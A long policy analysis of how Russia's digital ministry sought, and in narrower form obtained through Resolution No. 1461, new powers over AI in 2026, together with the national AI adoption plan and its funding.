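As a hypothetical example, suppose the Ministry of Health wants to let state hospitals use a program that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Its draft order requires a radiologist to confirm each result and hospitals to record the program's errors.

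Before the change, a department of the health ministry writes the order and posts it on the portal for comment. Developers complain that the error log is too detailed, and hospitals ask who will pay for it. The ministry also sends the text to Mintsifry because it concerns the use of AI. Mintsifry suggests that all hospitals record errors in the same electronic format. The health ministry can accept this or explain why it prefers its own form. The health ministry has the stronger claim to the subject because its statute covers medicine, while Mintsifry's does not cover AI. The health minister signs the order, the Ministry of Justice registers it, and hospitals must follow it.

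After the change, the drafting and public comments are the same, but the health minister needs Mintsifry's agreement before signing. Suppose that, besides a common format, Mintsifry now wants hospitals to run the program on GosTech so that other agencies can reuse it. The health ministry objects that scans are large files and a slow connection could delay urgent cases.

The two ministries would first seek a compromise, such as allowing hospitals with poor connections to run the program locally. If they failed, the health ministry could drop the order, accept the condition, or take the dispute to a deputy prime minister. Dmitry Grigorenko would be the natural choice, since both ministers sit on the AI subcommission he chairs. In each case Mintsifry would have gained bargaining power, even if the final order differed little from the first draft.

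If the same rules took the form of a government resolution, the health ministry could submit them to the cabinet with Mintsifry's objection attached, and the cabinet could then side with the hospitals.

In both versions, Roszdravnadzor, the federal service that supervises health care, would still register the program as a medical device, and none of the 15 published functions would let Mintsifry judge whether it misses tumours. Mintsifry could name radiology as a priority area, advise hospitals on how to introduce such programs and propose a way to measure the results. A private clinic would not be affected until a binding rule applied to it.

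### Coordinating adoption

Four of the functions in the press service's summary concern getting others to use AI. Mintsifry would coordinate AI adoption in public administration and key industries, choose priority areas, review regional digital transformation programmes, and write recommendations for public-sector organisations. By November, Kommersant was calling the task "detailed coordination".

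Coordination in this sense gives a ministry the right to ask for information, call meetings and propose a common plan. Maksut Shadayev still could not make the energy minister put AI into power stations without a decision by the cabinet, the prime minister or the AI subcommission. The subcommission also chooses priority areas, so its list could conflict with Mintsifry's unless the ministry prepared its own with Grigorenko's office.

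The regions would probably feel the effect sooner, because a governor who sends a digital transformation programme to Moscow for review has a practical reason to include what the reviewer wants. Rossiyskaya Gazeta calls this review *rassmotrenie*, or consideration, which is a weaker power than approval. Governors could in principle ignore the reviewer's comments, and how often they did would depend on whether federal money or their region's place in the national ranking was at stake.

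The recommendations would formally be the weakest instrument, since a state hospital or university could depart from them. But cautious managers tend to follow a ministry's written advice because it protects them if a project fails and auditors ask questions. The recommendations could therefore speed up adoption where managers have held back for fear of blame. They could also spread a mistake across thousands of organisations.

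Mintsifry was reorganising itself for this work. Its one department for AI and big data handled both development and adoption. According to Antipov, the new structure would split the work between two departments, one for the development of AI and information technology and the other for introducing AI services and digital platforms. The second would bring finished products into the state sector.

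That remit is narrower than the function the ministry asked for, which also covers key industries. Other ministries oversee factories, mines and farms and have the contacts in those industries, so Mintsifry would depend on them for most of what it knew about AI outside government offices. By the end of October, Mintsifry had set up a separate department for AI development, CNews reported, citing Vedomosti. It did so before the cabinet had approved the new functions, which suggests that it regarded the main decision as already made.

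### Proposing how to measure results

Mintsifry also asked to prepare proposals for evaluating how effectively Russia creates, develops and applies AI. It could only propose a method, which another body would have to adopt before any ministry or region had to use it.

The choice of method still matters. If an indicator counts how many agencies have installed an AI system, an agency can score well with a chatbot that nobody uses. Measuring how long people wait for a permit would require the agency to improve the service, but it may do so by hiring staff instead of using AI. Putin had already made speed of adoption the most important indicator in the annual ranking of regions, which rewards installing AI more than getting results from it.

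Mintsifry would propose how to measure the results of a campaign that it was also coordinating. The Ministry of Economic Development was in the same position when it led on AI and wrote the methods for calculating its own project's indicators. Publishing the methods and the underlying data would reduce the problem, as would having the Accounts Chamber, the state audit body, check a sample of the reported results, but the published functions mention neither step.

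### Developers, state data and the state platform

Newslab reports that Mintsifry would determine the measures to support developers, including tax breaks and grants, while Life.ru reports that it would develop them. Life.ru's version fits the law better, because Mintsifry could design a scheme, argue for it and later run it, but could not create one alone. A tax break requires parliament to change the Tax Code, and the Ministry of Finance defends tax revenue. A grant requires money in the budget and rules approved by the government.

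The press service singled out large foundation models as something the ministry would support. This matches the AI bill then before the Duma, which reserved state support for "sovereign" and "national" models. The function in the statute would let Mintsifry handle the government's side of that support.

Antipov and Newslab say that Mintsifry would regulate access to state data for AI training. That access could be worth more to developers than a grant, because Russian agencies hold tax records, land registers, medical files and court documents, and a model trained on them could do administrative work that a general chatbot does badly. The ministry already operated the platform of the National Data Management System, which connects state data sources, so it had a technical base to build on.

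This function comes closer to decision-making power than most of the others, and it would affect both the agencies that hold the data and the companies that want it. Mintsifry's rules could set out how a company applies, what form the data takes and how an agency removes names, but they could not override existing laws on medical confidentiality, tax secrecy or personal data. An agency that did not want to share would have strong arguments under those laws. If another ministry drafted rules that closed off its own data, Mintsifry could use its approval right to object.

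Mintsifry's position is strongest on GosTech, the shared platform on which state bodies build and run digital services. As the operator, the ministry can decide which AI tools the platform offers, and it asked for the job of providing them to users. Agencies already on GosTech would get the tools Mintsifry selected. Developers whose models were left out would lose an easy route to state customers, so the selection could affect the market even though it imposes no duty on anyone.

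Mintsifry would work on data centres and training, where other ministries hold the main powers. The energy ministry has to plan for the electricity that data centres need, and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education is responsible for the standards that universities follow. Mintsifry could say that graduates lacked a skill and ask for a change in the standard, but Newslab and Antipov describe its role as taking part in the review.

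The power over international cooperation would let the ministry negotiate joint projects with foreign partners and speak for Russia at technical meetings. It would not bind foreign governments or Russian companies, and the foreign ministry would remain responsible for treaties.

### What it might cost business

The explanatory papers estimate that about 28,000 companies might come under regulation. Antipov says these are firms and individual entrepreneurs in software development and information technology, excluding the smallest businesses. The papers estimate the companies' possible costs at 300 million to 3 billion roubles over six years.

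Spread evenly, the costs would be between about 11,000 and 107,000 roubles per company for the whole period. The upper figure is roughly 18,000 roubles a year, or about $230 at the early July exchange rate, which is a small sum for a software company with more than a handful of staff. But the costs would not fall evenly. A firm that trains large models could pay far more than the average, and one that writes accounting software might pay nothing.

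The tenfold range shows how little the ministry knew about the likely costs. Antipov notes that the papers describe the calculation as hypothetical and that the draft contains no specific requirements. The ministry was estimating the cost of rules that did not yet exist, presumably because Russian procedure calls for an estimate when a draft could affect business. The real costs would depend on later documents, such as the package on large models that, according to CNews, the ministry drew up with industry representatives in November.

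The count of companies is also doubtful, because it is based on software and IT firms, while many of the organisations that use AI on the public are banks, shops and clinics. In August CNews described the ministry's estimate as covering developers, owners of AI services and operators, including online marketplaces, and gave a total of nearly 3 billion roubles. The "3 billion" in the headline was therefore the top of July's range, applied to a wider group of companies than the July papers had counted. If the group did grow while the total stayed the same, the ministry had not recalculated the cost.

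### The ministry's reasons

In the papers that CNews saw in August, Mintsifry argued that Russia lacked systematic regulation of AI, that the rights and duties of people and companies involved with it were unclear, and that state support was insufficient. In its view, these gaps were holding back the development of neural networks and could leave the country behind in technology. It added that fast development without proper control would create more serious risks, including to people's lives and health.

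The division of work that Antipov describes supports the first point well. A company that wanted to train a medical model on state data, run it in a hospital and hire graduates to maintain it could have had to deal with five or six agencies, none of which was responsible for the whole. Naming a lead ministry would give such a company somewhere to start, but the other agencies would keep their powers, which come from their own statutes and from laws on health, security and education.

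The point that rights and duties are unclear is correct, but amending the ministry's statute does little to clarify them. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs to know whether to sue the hospital or the developer, and only a law or a court can settle that. Mintsifry proposed liability rules in its March draft, but the government dropped them in June. The amendment would let the ministry try again, as the body responsible for the field.

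The complaint about insufficient support was partly out of date by the time CNews reported it. The new AI law provided for support to developers of Russian models, but they could not receive any money until the government set up a procedure for obtaining it. Someone had to write that procedure, which is an argument for giving a ministry the task.

As for falling behind, a single lead ministry can remove some delays, but Russian developers' main constraints include shortages of computing power, money and skilled people. Only the functions on data centres, grants and training address these directly, and Mintsifry would need the consent of others for all of them. The approval right could slow things down, since it adds a required signature to other agencies' drafts. It would save time overall only if it prevented ministries from adopting contradictory rules that they later had to rewrite.

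The emphasis on control was stronger in August than in July. When the ministry published the draft, its press service spoke of a common approach to developing and introducing AI in public administration. CNews reported after the consultation that the changes were mainly meant to protect society and the state. Yet none of the 15 published functions mentions safety checks, inspections or the power to stop a dangerous system. The ministry could pursue safety by writing rules and approving drafts, but the amended statute would not let it shut down a harmful system that was already in use and broke no existing rule.

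### The dispute over marketplaces

The clearest objection from business came late in the consultation, when, according to CNews, lobbyists tried to have marketplaces such as Ozon and Wildberries excluded, arguing that the change would raise their costs. Mintsifry refused. In its papers, the ministry treated marketplaces as the largest operators of AI and, alongside developers and owners of AI services, as a possible source of threats to citizens.

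The experts CNews consulted sided with the ministry because they regarded online trade as the main place where ordinary people encounter AI's harmful effects. This is plausible, because far more Russians shop online than use a specialised AI system at work. Marketplace algorithms can decide which goods a buyer sees first and what discount appears, and sellers can use image generators to make a product look better than it is.

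The lobbyists' argument about costs was weak at this stage because the draft placed no duties on marketplaces and so created no immediate expense. They had better reason to worry about later, binding rules, since officials drafting them could cite any ministry paper that described marketplaces as AI operators that could endanger people. An exemption in August would have helped Ozon and Wildberries when those rules were drafted, which gave the ministry a reason to refuse it.

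The refusal also left open whether there would be rules for marketplaces' ranking and pricing systems, which would often fall outside the AI law. Mintsifry could propose such rules, but it would need a new law or a suitable existing one to make them binding on companies.

### "An enormous task", and an ambiguous one

CNews' experts were less certain about the ministry itself. Recalling their comments in November, CNews wrote that they had called the strengthening of Mintsifry's role a *sverkhzadacha* and acknowledged that it was ambiguous. The Russian word can mean either an exceptionally difficult task or an overriding purpose. Alongside "ambiguous", it seems to express doubt more than praise.

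The size of the task is a reasonable concern. The same officials may have to review drafts on AI in medicine, self-driving lorries and school exams within a few weeks, and they cannot be expert in all of these. Judging the substance of every draft would create a bottleneck, while signing drafts without reading them closely would add a delay with little benefit.

Mintsifry could limit the problem by checking only what the drafts have in common, such as data formats, definitions, security requirements and consistency with the AI law. The health ministry would then still decide what is medically sound. Mintsifry also had some experience, as agencies were already sending it their drafts. But the published functions do not limit its review to these common elements, and neither Antipov nor CNews mentions a deadline after which silence would count as consent. Such a deadline would address much of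 the worry about delay.

The change would also combine promotion and control of AI in one ministry. Mintsifry would encourage agencies to use AI, help developers, supply AI tools through its own platform, propose how to measure success and draft the rules that limit all these activities. A ministry under pressure to show fast adoption might hesitate to publish bad results or write a rule that slowed its own programme. Dividing the work between two departments would not solve this, since both report to the same minister.

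The government has a partial answer, because other agencies would keep powers that Mintsifry could not override: FSTEC and the FSB on the security of critical infrastructure, Roszdravnadzor on medical devices, and the Ministry of Finance on money. These bodies can stop a project that is insecure, medically unsafe or too expensive. They are less suited to protecting someone whom an algorithm has unfairly refused a benefit or a job, the kind of harm the March draft tried to address with explanations and human review.

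### The other ministries and the delay

Objections from inside the government are harder to trace. The July accounts by Antipov, Life.ru, Newslab and Sostav quote no other ministry, company or lawyer. Other ministries may still have objected, since Russian ministries usually settle such disputes in letters and closed meetings while a draft circulates for approval. Mintsifry's request for a right of approval had to go through the same process.

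The Ministry of Economic Development stood to lose the most status, but it had already given up the federal AI project and much of the related work. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education could accept Mintsifry having a say on educational standards as long as it kept the final decision itself. The agencies that hold large amounts of data had more to lose, because the draft would let another ministry regulate who could use that data.

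In July the ministry expected the resolution to take effect on 1 September. By late August, after the public consultation, CNews was reporting that a new version could take effect on 1 October. A month's delay is ordinary for a Russian draft and does not by itself suggest a dispute. At the start of November, the cabinet had still not acted on the amendments.

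## The cabinet meeting of 3 November 2026 and what followed

Within a week of its meeting on 3 November 2026, the Russian cabinet amended Mintsifry's statute to give the ministry new AI functions, according to ComNews' *Минцифры получило новые полномочия в сфере ИИ* (2026). These are much narrower than the functions the ministry requested in July. They cover only large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that the new AI law regulates, and the published list does not include a right to approve other agencies' drafts.

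### A separate department for AI

Mintsifry had prepared for a larger role. On 29 October, five days before the meeting, Vedomosti's *Минцифры выделило ИИ и большие данные в два отдельных департамента* (2026) reported that the ministry had split its department for AI and big data into separate departments. Deputy Minister Grigory Borisenko would continue to oversee both.

The plan Antipov described in July would have separated development from adoption, while the October split separated AI from data. Projects that train models on state data will probably need to work with both new departments, but the departments report to the same deputy minister, who can settle their disagreements.

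The ministry could set up the new department without waiting for the cabinet, because a Russian minister can rearrange departments by internal order, within the number the cabinet allows. The department therefore showed what work Mintsifry expected to do, but gave it no authority over anyone outside the ministry.

### What the cabinet announced

The cabinet's press service announced the agenda item, and Interfax reported it. Early on the morning of the meeting, Kommersant repeated Interfax's report that the cabinet would consider amending the resolution of 2 June 2008 to add powers for the "detailed coordination" of the introduction of AI technologies. CNews identified that resolution as No. 418, the ministry's statute.

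The phrase could describe drafts of very different scope. In July the ministry's press service had told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Mintsifry would coordinate AI adoption in public administration and key industries, among other functions. The November phrase included only this function, out of about 20 on the July list, and added the word "detailed". It was wider than the July version of the function because it did not limit coordination to those two fields.

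CNews interpreted the announcement broadly, writing that Mintsifry would coordinate "all" measures to introduce AI and linking the item to the ministry's July draft. The announcement alone did not support that interpretation, because it did not show how much of the draft remained after four months of negotiation.

### From public comment to publication

A ministry seeking a government resolution normally begins by posting a draft on the federal portal for public comment, as Mintsifry did on 3 July. It then answers the comments and revises the text. If the draft could impose costs on business, the Ministry of Economic Development assesses its impact. Mintsifry estimated such costs in its papers, so its draft presumably went through this step. That would have given the Ministry of Economic Development, which used to lead on AI, a formal chance to comment.

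The drafting ministry also sends the text to every agency whose work it affects, and the Ministry of Justice checks the legal wording. An agency can agree, ask for changes or object. Unresolved objections go to the government with the draft. A request for new powers is most likely to be narrowed at this stage, because its reviewers include the agencies that would lose some of their independence.

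The government's staff office, which Dmitry Grigorenko heads, then prepares the draft for a decision. The prime minister can sign many resolutions without discussion at a full cabinet meeting. If a draft reaches a meeting, ministers may adopt it, change it or send it back, and officials may still edit the wording afterwards. A draft's inclusion on an agenda therefore shows only that it is ready for discussion.

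A draft becomes law when the prime minister signs it and it receives a date and a number. For example, the Russian government's *Об утверждении Положения о национальной цифровой транспортно-логистической платформе Российской Федерации "ГосЛог"* (2026), an unrelated resolution that approved the statute of a digital platform for transport and logistics, has the number 139, the date 14 February and Mikhail Mishustin's name. It took effect on 1 March. The government publishes signed resolutions on the official legal portal, and those that set a ministry's legal status normally take effect seven days after publication, unless they name another date.

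### Resolution No. 1461

On 10 November ComNews reported that the government had adopted Resolution No. 1461, "On Amendments to Resolution of the Government of the Russian Federation No. 418 of 2 June 2008". The draft was still awaiting discussion on 3 November, so Mishustin must have signed it in the following week. If the government had also published it by then, it would normally have taken effect by about 18 November.

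ComNews lists the functions that the resolution adds:

- Mintsifry will analyse the development of large foundation models and work out ways to improve the legal rules on developing, introducing and using them.
- It will give state and local government bodies "methodological support" on such models, in order to make public administration more effective.
- It will work out incentives for developing, introducing and using them.

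The table compares this list with the functions that the press reported in July.

| Subject | July draft | Resolution No. 1461, as ComNews describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI as a whole | Large foundation models |
| Policy and rules | Making state policy and regulating the field | Analysing the models' development and proposing better rules |
| Other agencies' drafts on AI | Right of approval | Not listed |
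| Adoption | Coordination in public administration and key industries | Methodological support for state and local bodies |
| Help for developers | Working out support, including grants and tax breaks | Working out incentives |
| State data, data centres and AI tools on GosTech | Included | Not listed |
| Measuring results and reviewing regional programmes | Included | Not listed |
| Training, educational standards and international cooperation | Included | Not listed |

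ComNews may have left out minor points, but a major omission is unlikely. Vyacheslav Degtyarev of K2 NeuroTech, a Russian company that sells AI systems, told ComNews that the resolution made the ministry responsible for analysing models, making proposals on regulation, supporting public bodies and preparing incentives, which matches ComNews's list. A right to approve every agency's AI rules would have mattered a great deal to a supplier like his, so he would have had good reason to mention it.

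The change of subject from AI to large foundation models narrows the new functions considerably. A hospital's program for sorting chest X-rays, for example, would normally fall outside them. The health ministry could write rules for it without Mintsifry's agreement, although it would presumably have to send Mintsifry the draft, as before.

The verbs are also weaker. Methodological support usually means guidelines, model documents and answers to questions, which public bodies are free to ignore. In July the ministry proposed to write recommendations for public-sector organisations, which include state hospitals and universities, whereas the November wording refers to "bodies" of state and local government. Read literally, this covers a town administration but not the hospital it runs.

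Similarly, Mintsifry's power to work out ways to improve legal rules lets it draft a bill or a resolution on large models and argue for it, but not write binding rules itself. Contrary to predictions in July headlines, the list does not make the ministry Russia's AI regulator.

### Why the final version was narrower

Mintsifry's press service told ComNews that the government was bringing the ministry's statute into line with Federal Law No. 243-FZ, the AI law signed in July. According to Interfax (2026), that law sets out the powers of the president, the government, federal executive bodies, state corporations and the central bank in AI, so it was reasonable to update the statute of the ministry that would do much of the work. This also explains why every function on ComNews' list includes the law's term "large foundation models".

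It does not fully explain the cuts, because a ministry's statute can go beyond what a single law requires, as the July draft did. In July the press service had also mentioned a common approach to AI in public administration, but in its November statement to ComNews it mentioned only the law.

Opposition from other ministries is a likely cause. The approval right, the rules on access to state data, the work on data centres and the review of educational standards all overlapped with other agencies' responsibilities, and none of them is on ComNews' list. But the list also omits international cooperation and the supply of AI tools on GosTech, which Mintsifry already operates, and few agencies had an obvious reason to oppose those. The government therefore probably rewrote the draft around the new law instead of deleting disputed functions one at a time. Every ministry would also have found it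 easier to accept a short text based on wording that parliament had just passed.

Another possibility is that Resolution No. 1461 is a separate act and the longer July list is still under negotiation. This idea has some support, because none of the functions ComNews reports matches the phrase "detailed coordination". But the resolution amends the same document that was on the cabinet's agenda, and it appeared within a week of the meeting. The simpler explanation is that the press service loosely described a draft about advice and incentives, or described a version that ministers then changed. If the ministry still wants the rest of its list, it can propose another amendment.

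### The mortgage money on the same agenda

On 3 November the cabinet was also due to discuss funding for subsidised mortgages for employees of accredited IT companies, according to RB.RU's *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры* (2026). By 6 November the government had allocated 7.7 billion roubles (about $94 million) for them, according to ComNews' *Правительство выделило 7,7 млрд рублей на финансирование IT-ипотеки в 2026 году* (2026).

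The cabinet decides each agenda item separately, so the mortgage allocation did not show what had happened to the AI item. The government released the mortgage money by a directive, which has its own entry on the official legal portal under a number containing the date 5 November. Changing a ministry's statute takes a resolution, so the AI draft still needed a separate signed act.

The two items were easy to confuse because they were on the same agenda and involved the same ministry. The mortgage money comes from the government's reserve fund and goes to Mintsifry, which passes it to Dom.RF, the state housing finance company. Dom.RF compensates lenders for the income they lose by offering cheap loans. As a result, the government expects at least 102,500 people to receive a mortgage by the end of 2026. Mintsifry must report on the spending by 1 March 2027.

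### What companies expected from the resolution

The suppliers that ComNews interviewed did not expect an immediate effect. Degtyarev pointed out that the resolution places no new requirements on business and starts no funding programme. Nikita Vekesser, who leads AI products at the software company Orion Soft, said that practical changes would begin once there were specific support measures and clear rules for introducing the technology.

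Both expected the effect to appear first in state purchasing. Vekesser suggested that common criteria for quality, security and running costs would let agencies and municipalities compare products more easily and then copy uses that had worked elsewhere. Degtyarev argued that more precise task descriptions from customers would help developers plan their projects.

This is a sensible use of methodological support, particularly for a small town with no AI specialists. It depends on Mintsifry writing criteria that buyers find useful, because the reported functions give the ministry no way to make buyers use them. The AI subcommission is also responsible for criteria for Russian models, so the ministry would have to avoid issuing conflicting ones.

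Zaur Abutalimov, the chief executive of the video surveillance company Ivideon, said the resolution could affect the market if it led to measures that made development cheaper and adoption simpler. For developers, he said, the results would depend on who received computing power and data, how officials selected projects, and what happened to projects after their pilots. The July draft would have given Mintsifry a role in regulating access to state data and in developing data centres. Without those functions, the ministry will have to rely more on other agencies to get data and computing power to developers.

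All three men work for companies that could gain from state orders or subsidies, so their interest in both is unsurprising. Their comments are more useful as evidence of what the resolution leaves out, because suppliers need to know about new duties and funding.

### Shadayev's remarks and the documents of late November

On 12 November Maksut Shadayev spoke about AI at a CNews conference. The remarks CNews (2026) reported were mainly about the register of Russian software, a list of domestic products that have advantages in sales to the state. Shadayev said Mintsifry would not stop companies from registering software written with generative AI, even if they had used language models developed abroad.

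The ministry estimates that 90% of Russian software developers actively use such tools. Shadayev had not yet seen a rapid rise in applications to the register. He said companies were still learning the technology, building prototypes and solving individual tasks, and were not yet producing large systems that could replace whole classes of corporate software. He also warned them to watch their spending on AI services and to check the security of the code, since foreign models generate most of it.

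Shadayev acknowledged that Russian models were not yet widely used for writing code, and estimated that they were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Mintsifry, whose new functions include working out incentives, was considering support measures to encourage companies to choose Russian models, while leaving developers free to use foreign ones, at least for software in the register. In October, according to Kommersant, the ministry was already planning cheap loans for AI projects and grants for testing AI products.

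Work on the rules also continued. On 27 November, three days after the government session on the national AI plan, the news agency Prime reported in *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) that Mintsifry and IT industry representatives had drawn up a package of documents on regulating and developing large AI models. Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) specified that the package covered large foundation models, the same category as in Resolution No. 1461.

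The package may include some of the six government resolutions that the ministry said in October it was preparing under the AI law. Drafting them fits the ministry's new function of improving the legal rules on large models. Companies will not have to follow the resolutions until they have gone through the same process as the ministry's own statute, including agreement with the other ministries.

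## The national AI plan and the money behind it

On 24 November 2026 Mikhail Mishustin announced that the government had drafted its national plan for AI adoption, RIA Novosti reported. The plan contains most of the work that officials would have to coordinate. It has about 170 measures, and 32 agencies are responsible for meeting its targets.

The number of measures comes from Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who told Vesti on 8 October that each had a unit of measurement for every year. A week earlier, Rossiyskaya Gazeta had reported more than 170 "project indicators" in 16 sectors. The two figures are close enough that they probably refer to the same list, with roughly one indicator per measure. Each agency would then answer for about five indicators on average.

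### From Putin's order to a draft

Three weeks after Putin ordered the plan in November 2025, Mishustin said the government was working on it. The plan then covered generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in public administration, the regions and the sectors of the economy, according to TASS's *Russian government drafting plan to introduce AI across key sectors*. By autumn 2026 officials had dropped the word "generative" and were calling it a plan for introducing AI.

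The wider name matters for Mintsifry because the functions the ministry gained in November cover only large foundation models, which are only part of the plan.

The regions joined the work in February 2026, at a meeting of the data economy commission of the State Council, a presidential advisory body that includes the governors. Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region, chairs the commission and told the meeting that the commission and the regions were to propose successful practices for others to copy, according to *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (Институт развития информационного общества, 2026). Vorobyov also sits on the government's AI subcommission, so he could take the regions' proposals there himself.

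Besides the measures, the draft has a section on support for developers and for companies that introduce AI, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. It also proposes removing administrative barriers, meaning specific rules and procedures that slow AI down. These barriers concern access to data, the conditions in which developers work, the introduction of finished products and the infrastructure they need. The subcommission's working groups drew up the list with government agencies and the AI industry.

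Removing these barriers may be difficult because each rule change will need the cooperation of the agency responsible for that rule. On 30 September, Putin told the government to ensure the collection of data for training national AI models, according to a Vesti headline. However, Mintsifry did not receive the power over state data that it had requested in July.

### How the indicators work

The AI subcommission reviewed the plan's performance indicators for 2027 to 2030 at the end of September. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing Grigorenko's office, reports that the indicators set the fields in which agencies will use AI, the targets and who is responsible for meeting them. Other indicators, for whole sectors and for the country, will track how the AI market develops and how widely organisations use AI.

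The newspaper's account gives no indicators or target values, but an indicator could, for example, cover medical imaging. Mishustin said in November that almost a quarter of chest X-ray and CT examinations already involved AI. A hypothetical indicator could require that share to reach 40% in 2028 and 60% in 2030, with the Ministry of Health responsible.

The health ministry could report its progress on such an indicator every year, and an outsider could check the figure against hospital records. But like a count of installed systems, the indicator would measure only how much AI is used. An indicator of effect would have to measure something like the time between a scan and a diagnosis, or the number of tumours that radiologists missed. Those figures take longer to collect and also depend on things other than AI, such as the number of radiologists.

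Grigorenko said that the plan would let the government stop counting AI products and start assessing their real effect on the economy, social services and public administration. This is a sensible aim. The yearly units would help if they measure effect, but the indicators of how widely organisations use AI don't. Whether the plan does what he described therefore depends on how the 170 or so project indicators are worded.

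It also depends on how ambitious the targets are. Russian universities produced 8,500 graduates in AI subjects in 2025, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the cabinet's press service. That was 20% more than planned, so the target must have been about 7,100. The universities may have done unusually well, or officials may have set an easy target, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone. An agency that helps set its own target has a reason to prefer a low one.

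### A deadline that slipped

After Grigorenko spoke on 8 October, Vedomosti reported that the government intended to adopt the plan by the end of the month, and Vesti's headline was similar. But Vesti quoted him as saying that he expected adoption "within the next month", which would allow until about 8 November. The government missed both dates, and Mishustin was still speaking of a draft on 24 November.

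He made the announcement at a strategic session on the introduction and regulation of AI. Strategic sessions are discussions among ministers and invited officials, who this time included the mayor of Moscow, Sergei Sobyanin. These sessions do not adopt legal acts, so the government would most likely approve the plan by directive to give it force.

On 1 December the economist Mikhail Delyagin still called the plan a draft in a favourable blog post about the session, *Правительство Мишустина содействует развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A delay of a few weeks is normal for a document that 32 agencies have to accept. Grigorenko had also given a looser deadline, saying that the government had to adopt the plan in 2026 because it was already drawing up budgets around it.

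That reason matters more than the exact date. Russia's parliament normally passes the next year's budget in the autumn, so agencies had to request money for 2027 before they knew their final targets. If a target changed late in the negotiations, the agency responsible would have to find the money within its existing budget or wait for an amendment. But Grigorenko said many of the measures had in effect already begun, which reduces the harm from a late start and also suggests that part of the plan is work agencies would have done anyway.

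### Who does what

Mintsifry's clearest task concerns AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step jobs by searching for data and using other programs. The draft plan has a separate strand on them. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports that the ministry is testing Russian agents that would help officials analyse legal acts, documents and data. The government intends to expand the use of agents later, first within public administration and then in other sectors. At the November session, Mishustin called for wider use of agents and closer attention to their cybersecurity, Vesti reported.

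Mintsifry will also spread AI through the GosTech platform. Mishustin said in October that federal, regional and municipal institutions would get ready-made Russian AI products through it, according to CNews. A small town could then use a tool that Mintsifry had already selected instead of buying and installing its own. The ministry can spread AI this way without giving anyone an order.

Bodies other than the digital ministry are responsible for most of the sector targets. Only the Ministry of Health can change how state hospitals work with scans, and the agriculture ministry has the contacts with farms. Schools and universities also have a role. More than 1,000 schools offer an optional AI course for pupils in years 5 to 11, and 22 universities in 13 regions take part in Top-AI, a project that has almost 9,500 students and trains specialists such as developers and data architects.

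Regions are expected to supply examples, and some are also spending their own money. Tatarstan will allocate 5 billion roubles to its AI programme for 2026 to 2030, according to Ilya Nachvin of Realnoe Vremya. For 2026 the region planned two AI laboratories, a chatbot for farmers, AI clubs for schoolchildren and the use of AI to check homework. Only some of these would help meet a productivity target. A governor who has to show progress quickly may still prefer a chatbot to a slow change in how a hospital works.

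### Money the government has committed

In September 2023 Mishustin said the federal budget had allocated 5.2 billion roubles to AI for 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* (2023). The first federal AI project ended that year, so the figure gives a sense of scale but is only a weak guide to the current project's budget.

Companies can also apply for grants from an older programme for "especially significant projects", which helps Russian firms replace foreign software. In August the government was considering raising the maximum share of a project's cost that a grant can cover from 50% to 80%, according to Govorit Moskva's *Кабмин проработает дополнительные меры господдержки ИИ-проектов* (2026). Grigorenko's office said then that 24 more projects in areas including industry, trade, farming and transport had joined the list.

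Kommersant reported that by 11 September the government had made the change for projects based on Russian AI and for defence companies' projects. For a project costing 100 million roubles, the company's own share falls from at least 50 million to at least 20 million. State money therefore supports fewer projects. A billion roubles in grants used to support projects worth at least 2 billion, but at the new maximum it supports projects worth 1.25 billion.

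The government relaxed another condition at the same time, because applications in the previous round had not fully met the criteria. Applicants can now commit either to reaching a certain revenue or to supplying the product to other customers after the project ends. The second option suits the national plan, which depends on copying what works. But a company can install a product for customers who barely use it, so revenue is better evidence that customers want it.

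Mintsifry opened applications under the new rules on 14 September, according to Prime. The grants are worth up to 2 billion roubles (about $25 million), according to a trade press headline, Sostav's *Минцифры объявило отбор ИИ-проектов на гранты до 2 млрд рублей* (2026). The wording suggests that this is the limit for each grant, though it could be the total for the round. Sostav also describes the projects as AI projects, but the competition is open to companies that improve and introduce Russian software in place of foreign products, with or without AI.

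### Money Mintsifry has proposed

The largest new sum is still a proposal. In October Kommersant reported that Mintsifry wanted to spend up to 10 billion roubles a year (about $120 million) on grants and subsidised loans for AI. In November it added that the grants would pay for pilot tests, in which an organisation tries out an AI product before deciding whether to adopt it.

This money would support far more in subsidised loans than in grants. A grant costs the state its full value, while a subsidised loan usually costs it only the difference between the bank's normal interest rate and the rate the borrower pays. If the bank would normally charge 18% and the borrower pays 8%, the state covers the other 10 percentage points, so 1 billion roubles of subsidy supports 10 billion roubles of loans for a year. Loans suit companies with a steady income, but a pilot grant is more useful to a hospital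 or a start-up that is unsure whether a product works.

The support seems to cover narrower AI products as well as models with "sovereign" or "national" status. If so, it goes beyond the incentives for large foundation models that Mintsifry must work out under Resolution No. 1461. The resolution does not prevent Mintsifry from supporting narrower products, since information technology is already one of the ministry's fields.

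Businesses support the idea and are waiting for detailed selection criteria, which will largely determine what the money achieves, according to Kommersant. If officials choose pilots by how new the technology is, the money may go to impressive demonstrations that end when the grant does. They could instead pay part of the grant only after the customer has bought the product. This would favour tools that people keep using, but small firms would bear more of the risk.

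Three smaller ideas were also under discussion in the autumn:

- In September Mintsifry and companies were discussing subsidies for the cost of assembling good training data, Kommersant reported.
- Experts proposed vouchers of 500,000 to 3 million roubles for each AI team to spend on infrastructure, according to Vedomosti. At about $6,000 to $37,000, a voucher could pay for a small team's experiments but not for training a large model.
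- The job of awarding AI grants to small firms and start-ups might move from the Russian Foundation for Information Technology Development (RFRIT) to the Foundation for Assistance to Innovations (FSI), as Vedomosti reported in late October.

The last idea would change who chooses the winners without adding any money. RFRIT is the fund through which Mintsifry usually gives grants to IT companies, while FSI supports small innovative firms in many fields. FSI would bring more experience with start-ups. Mintsifry could lose some influence over the selection, unless the government let it set the rules for FSI to follow.

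The table separates the sums by status.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All federal AI funding in 2024 | 5.2 billion roubles | Mishustin announced the allocation in 2023 |
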